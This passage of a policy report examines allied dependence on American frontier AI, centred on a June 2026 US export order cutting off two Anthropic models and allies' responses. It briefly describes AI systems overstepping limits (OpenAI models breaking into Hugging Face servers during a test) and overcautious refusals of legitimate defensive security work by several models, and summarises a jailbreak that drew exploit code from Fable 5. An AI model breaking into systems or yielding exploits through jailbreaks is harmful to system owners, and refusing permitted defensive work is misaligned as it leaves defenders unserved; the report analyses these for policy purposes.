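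The continuing costs also differ. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion, roughly what Europe first expected to pay for Galileo. But such chips soon become outdated, and the cost of frontier AI rises steeply every year. GPS improved slowly, partly because the Air Force replaced satellites only when they failed, so Europe could arrive eight years late and still have a competitive system. An AI model eight years behind the frontier would be of little use. Galileo is therefore much better evidence that allies will want their own frontier models than that they will build them.

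In other ways, the comparison with GPS understates an ally's exposure. GPS receivers don't transmit, so the United States learns nothing about their users, and it can deny the signal only to a whole area. The supplier of a hosted AI model can see what customers ask and can cut off one country without affecting others.

### Why a second system did little harm

American officials acknowledged in 1998 that two compatible systems would be more dependable than one. By January 2004 the U.S. State Department (2004) was promoting the prospect of "better, more reliable service to civil users around the world". More satellites help most in cities, where buildings block the view of the sky. Beidleman cites tests in London in which GPS was accurate to five metres only 17 per cent of the time.

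A second system is also a backup. If each system failed for one hour in every thousand and the failures were unrelated, a receiver that could use either would lose both for about one hour in a million. Real failures can be related, because both systems send weak signals on similar frequencies, and a jammer or a solar storm can disrupt them together. But when Galileo's services failed for about a week in July 2019, most receivers continued with GPS.

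Europe did face some pressure to hurry, because international rules required it to launch a first satellite by 13 February 2006 or lose its claim to the frequencies. It launched one in December 2005. If that satellite had failed, Europe would have lost money and perhaps the frequencies, but few other people would have been at risk. Few were at risk in 2014 either, when a rocket left two Galileo satellites in the wrong orbits. The main danger to other countries was that Galileo would interfere with American forces or help their enemies. Europe and the United States greatly reduced that danger by moving Europe's secure signal a few megahertz away from the American military's M-code signal.

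## June 2026: the United States cuts allies off from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Europe built Galileo partly because the United States might one day withhold GPS, and in June 2026 the United States withheld AI models that its allies were already using. For eighteen days, an export-control order barred Anthropic from supplying Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to foreigners without a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Approved American organisations began to regain the more powerful Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The European Union's cybersecurity agency did not get Mythos 5 until September.

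### The rule that ranked allies

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 had tried to control frontier AI by sorting countries into three tiers. The eighteen favoured allies included Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, according to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models*.

The rule covered chips and model weights, but not the use of hosted models. A company in a less favoured country might have struggled to import chips, but it could still have paid an American developer to use its models.

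The Commerce Department announced the rule's rescission on 13 May 2025, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation" (press release cited in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Rozenshtein (2026), however, writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, nearly four months earlier. After the rescission, American export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips.

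### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than most human experts. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

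Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. No EU institution had access, although Mythos had found security flaws in systems that European banks and governments relied on. The Next Web describes weeks of demands from euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank. OpenAI offered the European Commission one of its own new models.

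Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and invited it to arrange access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 2 June it opened Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of fourteen countries that the *Financial Times* obtained from a person familiar with the matter. The list included Australia, France, Germany, Japan and India. India had not been among the eighteen countries the US government favoured in 2025, so Anthropic's selection of friendly countries differed somewhat from the government's.

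Britain's absence from the list is weak evidence that Anthropic had excluded it. The list covered only the new organisations and was incomplete, since Anthropic had spoken of more than fifteen countries. Britain's AI Security Institute was also helping to test the safeguards on Anthropic's next model at about this time.

That model came out on 9 June in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

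An ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency had no active access to Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and ENISA and Anthropic were still discussing how to make access secure. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) nevertheless states that the EU lost its access a few days after Anthropic offered it. The EU therefore lost only an offer, unlike people and businesses across Europe, who lost a product they had been using for three days.

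### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

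Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) appeared on 12 June, and a later letter from five senators also describes a shutdown within hours, though Chatham House dates the shutdown to 13 June. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an allied ministry could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

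Anthropic described the order as an instruction to suspend all foreign access. Lutnick's wording, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was narrower. It set a licence requirement, so the department could in principle have licensed British or Japanese users and refused Chinese ones.

Sir Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that American officials expected that if the restrictions were lifted, they would be lifted worldwide rather than ally by ally. The 2025 rule would have treated the closest allies much better than China, but for these two models they now faced the same licence requirement as China.

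### How using a model became an export

Export controls usually apply to something a foreigner ends up holding, such as a chip, a design or a copy of source code. A customer with hosted access only sends questions and gets answers, without holding any such item.

The Commerce Department had long treated this sort of service as outside its powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department held that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The bill had not become law by June.

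Lutnick relied on two existing provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had regularly sent these "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but it had never sent one that covered all foreigners worldwide.

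Lawyers disagreed about whether this was legal. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought it was at least plausibly legal. Under the regulations, controlled technology includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, for example if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. The department had also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

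The government might reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the department does not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

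No court settled the question before the order ended. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. In July the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The legal theory could matter more to allies than the eighteen-day cutoff did. If using a hosted model is an export, the department can cut foreign customers off from any American AI service by writing privately to the supplier, without warning or a new law. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which the department was concerned only with models that can produce dangerous hacking tools. That reading would still cover the models that allied cyber defenders most want.

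### Was the danger real?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models.

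Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its first statement, it said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It then spent two weeks examining the evidence with the government and Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

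The Kimi result weakens the government's argument, because Chinese intelligence officers did not need Fable 5 for this task if a freely available Chinese model could do it.

Security specialists made a similar case in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer. More than 40 people had signed by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and the number later passed 100. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Code that demonstrates a flaw can help an attacker, but security teams also need it to understand what they are fixing. Stamos added that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete automated attacks.

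These are good objections to recalling Fable 5 over the Amazon report, though someone might have used the same jailbreak technique to get something worse than one exploit. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product. It also says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The objections apply less well to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But the Amazon report was not about Mythos 5, and only vetted partners had that model.

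Some observers suspected a political motive for the export order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were still fighting over the label in court. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities.

On either explanation, allies were not the target. Théodore Christakis, a law professor based in France, argues in *The Anthropic episode* against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The evidence supports him. Americans lost the models too, and the administration negotiated with Anthropic over safeguards, not with allied governments over policy. In Snyder's terms, the order gave allies more reason to fear abandonment than entrapment.

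That may not have reassured them much. An ally can avoid a deliberate punishment by doing what the stronger state wants, but it could have done nothing to prevent this cut-off. Britain had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. According to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the American government had also tested and approved the model. Despite both reviews, the cut-off came three days after the launch.

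Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, using four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. A public threshold based on such a scale would help allies predict when Washington might intervene, but only if the American government agreed to follow it.

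### American organisations first

On 26 June, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The French government's cyber defenders still could not use the model, even though a French engineer at a listed American company could. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

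He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, some Americans could use the version with fewer safeguards, while no one could use the safer version.

The same day, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models to what it called a "small group of trusted partners". It had told the government who they were. The government had asked for the limit but had not issued an export order, so OpenAI was formally acting voluntarily. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and hoped to make the models widely available within weeks. For allies outside the group, the immediate effect was much the same as that of a legal ban, and they had no published decision to challenge.

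Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the American government expanded early access to its most advanced models, computing power for testing them, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

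Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, the date some accounts give, but users got it back on 1 July. Anthropic added a note that day saying that access to both models was restored, though only a set of American organisations had regained Mythos 5. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government on extending access to its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, so Washington still had a say in which allies could use the model even though the licence requirement had gone.

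### What allies could use by September

In early July the Commission said it was looking forward to more talks about Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA may use the model only for defence. It did not get Mythos 5.1, a newer version that Anthropic had released to approved partners on 1 September.

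| | Before 12 June | 12–30 June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public in allied countries | Fable 5, from 9 June | Older models | Fable 5 |
| Approved American organisations | Mythos models for Glasswing partners | Mythos 5, from 26 June | Mythos 5 |
| ENISA | An offer of Mythos | No access | Mythos 5, from September |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Tests of the original Mythos and of Fable 5's safeguards | No British exemption | No testing of Mythos 5.1 before release |

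The export order was in force for only eighteen days, so it explains only part of ENISA's wait of more than three months. The EU also had to set up secure arrangements for using the model, and Techzine describes months of wrangling over what ENISA would be allowed to do.

OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a warning about the model's hacking abilities, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. So by September Washington was not preventing all allied access to the best American models, and an ally's access depended heavily on which company it dealt with.

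European pressure may have helped. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament had called for ENISA to get access. From 2 August, the Commission could enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover the most powerful general-purpose models, and it had said it would use those powers to obtain Mythos if necessary. The Commission has not said whether this pressure influenced Anthropic.

Giving ENISA the previous version just after a newer one came out looks a little like the deal Stafford and Trager describe for sharing older discoveries. But ENISA can only test the model, and Anthropic or the American government could end the arrangement.

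The 30 June settlement did not rule out another cut-off. On 3 August, five senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration that allies might "question whether U.S. systems will be reliably available when needed" and turn to Chinese models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked what standards the government would use for future restrictions and how it would avoid disrupting allied users' access, and requested an answer within 30 days.

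## What the excluded allies did after June 2026

Within days of the cut-off, politicians in allied countries called for their own AI. The clearest result by December was Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral that came close to the best Chinese open-weight models but remained well behind the leading American ones. The largest European spending plans predated the cut-off.

### Speeches

*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected reactions from the first four days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said that AI capability had become the central question for national defence. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign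 government could switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president gave a similar warning.

Few of these people had money to spend. Apart from Narayan and the president, they were mostly members of parliaments, former ministers or candidates for office.

Some experts also doubted that Europe should respond by racing. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, thought Europe should develop smaller and more efficient models. She questioned whether catching up would be worth the cost if European models were only a few percentage points behind.

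### Commitments before and after 12 June

The European Commission had published its plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology nine days before Lutnick's letter. Its Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June aimed for about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. It included a proposed law to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. According to Nolan, the Commission had not yet confirmed how it would finance the plan, and only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

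Other allied governments had also made large commitments before the cut-off.

| Date | Who | Commitment | Sum | Before or after 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Canada | Computing power for researchers and companies | C$2 billion | Before |
| November 2024 | Japan | Support for chips and AI until 2030 | More than ¥10 trillion | Before |
| February 2025 | EU | InvestAI, including four or five very large computing centres | €200 billion target | Before |
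| February 2025 | France | Data centres and other AI projects, mostly with private money | €109 billion in pledges | Before |
| August 2025 | South Korea | Five company-led teams to build national models | ₩530 billion | Before |
| November 2025 | Germany | A computing centre in Munich, by Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia | €1 billion | Before |
| April 2026 | Britain | Investment in British AI companies | £500 million | Before |
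| 3 June 2026 | EU | Technological Sovereignty Package | €422 billion target | Before |
| June 2026 | Britain | AI hardware plan, including a supercomputer due in 2030 | £1.1 billion | Same month |
| September 2026 | An EU-backed fund, Luxembourg and France's state investment bank | Shares in Mistral | Part of a €3 billion round | After |
| September 2026 | Australia | Invitation to Anthropic to set up a "second home" there | – | After |

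These sums should not be added together. The British £500 million is public money for investment in companies, while the EU's €422 billion is a target that depends partly on investors who have made no commitments. Japan's figure includes support for chip factories. South Korea's is small by comparison, but it goes directly towards training models.

Britain's hardware plan appeared in the same month as the cut-off. Whichever came first, the cut-off can explain little of the plan, because governments need more than a fortnight to design a supercomputer programme.

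Many of the older projects would not have made the allies independent anyway. A government that builds a national data centre to avoid relying on an American cloud company, for example, may still fill it with American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS's April 2026 index of national AI programmes, in which about 70 per cent of projects had at least one foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American.

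New funding also takes time to produce computing power. Britain's public AI capacity grew from about 2 exaFLOPS to 21 in the year after January 2025 (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). Most of the growth came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the government had planned well before January 2025. A large computing centre that an ally ordered because of the cut-off is unlikely to open before 2027.

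### Mistral's money

Mistral was the EU's most credible developer of large models, and many politicians who wanted European AI mentioned it. Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in April 2023.

By 16 June it was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. In September it announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. At June's exchange rate, €3 billion was worth about $3.5 billion, and the valuation was only about 5 per cent higher than the one reported in June. The cut-off had happened only four days before 16 June, so talks on that scale had probably already begun. The cut-off may have made investors more willing to sign, but it did not noticeably increase the amount they invested.

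Mistral's investors also make it less clearly a European national champion. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round. One of the two co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the European Commission's. American investors also took part, including Nvidia, which makes Mistral's chips. Mistral can protect European customers from an order to an American AI developer, but the United States could still restrict Mistral's supply of new chips.

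### Mistral's model

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Its previous large model used 3,000 chips of an older type.

*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months, so Mistral could have started after the cut-off. But it must already have had most of the chips, the data centre and the research team, which had grown to about 300 people. The new investment came too late to pay for much of the training. In June people were already sharing jokes about an enormous Mistral model, and Franzen thinks the jokes reflected a real expectation that the company was preparing one.

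The model was a considerable achievement for its cost. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) gives its scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well AI agents carry out programming tasks. The preview completed 28 per cent of the tasks, and the final version completed 41 per cent after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. That matched GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, but Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent.

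Outside assessments were less enthusiastic than Mistral's own. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) judged that it could not rival the models of Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) called the finished model "mid-pack".

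Large 4's strongest results were in cyber defence. On one test, in which models had to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then repair it, Mistral reported that Large 4 scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model. Several leading American models scored close to zero because they refused the task, so the scores reflect whether a model would attempt the work as well as how skilled it was. A model that attempts such work may be useful to an allied government that needs to test its own systems, but it would also be useful to attackers.

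Britain also had a national model under way. A consortium of British companies was training it on Isambard-AI and planned to release it with open weights in late 2026. The project was already in the news on 9 June, three days before the cut-off.

### Running models at home

Most governments can run a good model on their own computers for far less than it costs to train one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic computing centre to run models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

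A government still needs substantial hardware to run a downloaded model. The developer of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that the British and American institutes tested in July, recommends at least 64 specialised processors. A ministry without that hardware would have to rent it, possibly from an American company.

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that continuity had become the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare, who worried about losing access to closed models. Stock's company sells an alternative, so his account is weak evidence of how many customers switched. But the worry is plausible, and published weights address it because customers can keep running a model they have downloaded.

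Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved some public-sector systems off Microsoft products before June. In June, France's domestic intelligence agency said it would replace Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with the French firm ChapsVision, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Germany's equivalent agency made a similar change. Neither agency could have chosen a new supplier for such sensitive work in a few days, so these decisions probably reflect a broader distrust of American technology.

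### Turning to Chinese models

The five senators who wrote to the administration in August feared that the cut-off would push allies towards China. Chinese open-weight models were the easiest substitute. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best of them could do most of what Fable 5 did, although they were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

In July, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's security team first tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards made them refuse much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The American government had nothing to do with the switch. Defenders can lose the use of an American model because its developer made it too cautious, even when nobody has restricted access.

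Kazakhstan, which is not an American ally, was the clearest case of a government trying to work with both sides. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for AI. Three weeks later it became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, as Chan and Tang (2026) describe in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*. Closer allies such as Japan, South Korea and Britain, which also belong to Pax Silica, would find it harder to work with both sides because their armed forces and intelligence services share secrets with the United States.

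Beijing may restrict future models, and allies face a similar risk from Washington. After reports in July that Washington might restrict access to Chinese models, 179 American start-up founders and companies wrote in protest. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store copies of the weights and keep machines that can run them. A saved copy would still work under either restriction, though it would gradually become outdated.

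### Bargaining for better access

Britain's weekend of lobbying in June was the fastest response to the cut-off and the one most clearly caused by it. The EU also bargained. In July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that included creating regular ways for Europeans to get secure access to advanced models. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September.

Australia tried to make itself useful to the supplier, Anthropic. Around the start of September, its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, went to San Francisco and invited the company to make Australia its "second home". He offered political stability, good infrastructure and membership of Five Eyes, Australia's intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

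An Australian data centre would not necessarily give Australia control. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* points out that Anthropic regularly retires its models, so even a perfect agreement on today's model could be of little use in six months. Australia would need a promise that also covers future models. Even a version trained on secret Australian data would depend on an American company for updates, and American law would still apply to the underlying model.

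Britain had already chosen to rely more on American companies. In September 2025 it announced the Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States. Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* reported that the deal promised $200 billion of investment from American firms and warned that it would deepen Britain's dependence. The cut-off showed that close ties had not protected British users, though it did not prove the warning right about every part of the deal.

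Allies with something the Americans need should be able to bargain harder. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recommends finding chokepoints, parts of the AI supply chain that others cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies also have important roles. But withholding such products would hurt the ally's own companies and might provoke American retaliation. Britain has less leverage. *Locked in*, a report by the British think tank IPPR, concludes that Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint on its own, even after ambitious reforms.

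Access can also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology. An ally that bargains from a weak position should expect this kind of entrapment.

All four responses continued after June, but the evidence that they grew is stronger for some than for others. Mistral gained money and a much better model, Large 4, so the effort to train European models clearly grew, though not at the frontier. Large 4 also gave governments a European model they could run themselves. Bargaining expanded too, and ENISA's new access is one result. The turn to Chinese models is the hardest to measure, because anyone can download the weights without telling the developer how they will use them.

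### Could an ally keep up?

An ally that wanted to train frontier models would need far more computing power than Mistral had. Woodward and Rogoyski treat a cluster of 100,000 processors as the normal scale for frontier work in 2026. The gap looks like this:

| Computing centre | Processors | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | – | About 5 megawatts |
| Mistral's cluster for Large 4 | 3,800 | 10 megawatts |
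| A typical frontier cluster | 100,000 | 130–180 megawatts |
| Colossus 2, United States | About 550,000 | – |

Five EU computing centres with 100,000 processors each, the top of the EU's planned range, would together hold fewer processors than Colossus 2. Mistral could buy roughly one such cluster with its new €3 billion if it spent the money on nothing else.

Training costs are also rising steeply. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that developing a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for a late-2027 model. Hardware makes up about half to two-thirds of the total, and research staff make up most of the rest. European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry.

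However, matching an old model gets cheaper quickly, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. That is three halvings in two years, so an ally could match a model that used $400 million of computing power in 2026 for about $50 million in 2028, even if chips did not improve. By then the leaders would be training something much better.

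A model two years behind would still be useful. Much of cyber defence is reading logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, and an older model can help with all of that. It would be less useful against attackers who had the newest models.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect the gap between the leaders and countries with little AI capability to grow. They think no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to an independent frontier capability. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, makes a similar argument about independence in every layer of AI, from chips to finished models. On that view, governments can choose only between kinds of dependence.

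### The case for pooling

Working together might let several allies do what none could do alone. Four days after the cut-off, Nolan reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that Europe and similar powers could coordinate enough existing and planned computing power to produce frontier models within a few years. It also finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of those who left these countries might return for an ambitious project.

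The figure for researchers is less encouraging than it sounds, because it includes people born in an allied country who now work for an American company. But some researchers will leave American companies to build something in Europe, as Mistral's founders did. The United States has also become less attractive to newcomers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there fell by 80 per cent in 2025.

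Countries other than the United States and China have only about 10 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, which is probably enough in total for one frontier training run. But the processors are spread across many places and mostly used for other work, while training a frontier model usually requires a large number of them in one place, or a few well-connected places, for months. To build a shared project, governments would have to agree to give up their own and decide where to put it.

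The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that individual states can keep pace with the frontier, and they recommend pooling for more modest purposes. The Oxford Martin School thinks a group of states could reach the frontier, but that staying there would probably take significantly more investment. A coalition might therefore build one frontier model and fall behind again within a year or two.

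Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a lower goal. It argues that although no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, a group could preserve a meaningful choice between them. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, likewise suggests partnerships in which each country contributes what it does best. IPPR wants Britain to manage its dependence on American models by working with countries that bring substantial capabilities of their own. These proposals are more realistic because they do not require a frontier model, but allies would still need American or Chinese suppliers for the most capable systems.

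### How access can help an ally build

An ally with access to a better model can use it to improve its own through distillation. Engineers keep the stronger model's best answers and train the weaker model to produce similar ones. This can take much less computing power than training the stronger model did.

The method works better with a copy of the weights than with hosted access. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability. Suppose the teacher gives "bridge" a probability of 70 per cent, "tunnel" 25 per cent and "ferry" 5 per cent. A customer with hosted access normally sees only the word the model chose. Someone with the weights can see all the probabilities, and can train the student to match them by making this sum as small as possible:

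−Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here *p(w)* is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, and *q(w)* is the student's. For a given teacher, the sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student therefore learns that "bridge" was the best choice and that "tunnel" was a reasonable alternative.

An ally that only rents a model can still save its answers, keep them if the supplier later cuts off access, and use them to train a model of its own. Stafford and Trager's account of hosted access leaves out this method, called distillation. American developers generally forbid it when the resulting model would compete with theirs, and they can close the accounts of customers who try. Chatham House suggests that middle powers could instead explore partnerships with frontier laboratories and do more research into distillation. Under such a partnership, a developer could allow an ally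 to make a smaller model for agreed uses.

A cut-off stops an ally from collecting more of a model's answers. In June the loss was small, because Fable 5 was new and other strong models remained available. A future cut-off could matter more in a scenario Winter-Levy describes, where AI advances fast, developers learn to prevent distillation, and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives grows. The United States would then have more reason to restrict access, and allies would find its models harder to replace.

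Distillation alone would not make an ally a leader. A student model mostly learns what its teacher model can already do, so it cannot improve much further until someone builds a better teacher. Allies can also distil open-weight models, including Chinese ones, without an American company's permission.

### Did the cut-off cause any of this?

The order lasted less than three weeks, and few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days before it. The cut-off probably mattered more because it proved the United States would withdraw access than because it interrupted work.

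The cut-off clearly caused some lobbying and many of the speeches. It probably also made companies ask more often about backup models, although the best evidence for that comes from a company that sells them. It may have helped Mistral close its funding round. There is little reason to think it caused the EU's sovereignty package, the British programmes or most of the work on Large 4, because those were already finished or well under way. On the four questions for separating the effect of sharing from an ally's other motives, the cut-off looks like the McMahon Act, in that it strengthened the case for existing plans rather than starting a new programme.

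Better data could show whether it did more than that. Monthly figures from mid-2025 onwards on how much allied governments spent on hosted American models, European models and Chinese models would show whether spending changed direction in June or followed an existing trend. Researchers could also compare organisations that lost access to Anthropic's models with similar ones that used another supplier. If the share running a backup model at home rose from 10 to 25 per cent in the first group and from 10 to 18 per cent in the second, the difference of 7 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the effect of losing access directly. It would probably understate the total effect, because the second group also knew about the loss of access and may have added backups in response.

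For frontier models, the most useful evidence would be the processor orders and electricity contracts that governments or companies signed in the second half of 2026, compared with their plans in May. If a government doubled its planned cluster after June, that would be stronger evidence of a change in course than a speech.

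## Safety in AI programmes outside the leading American laboratories

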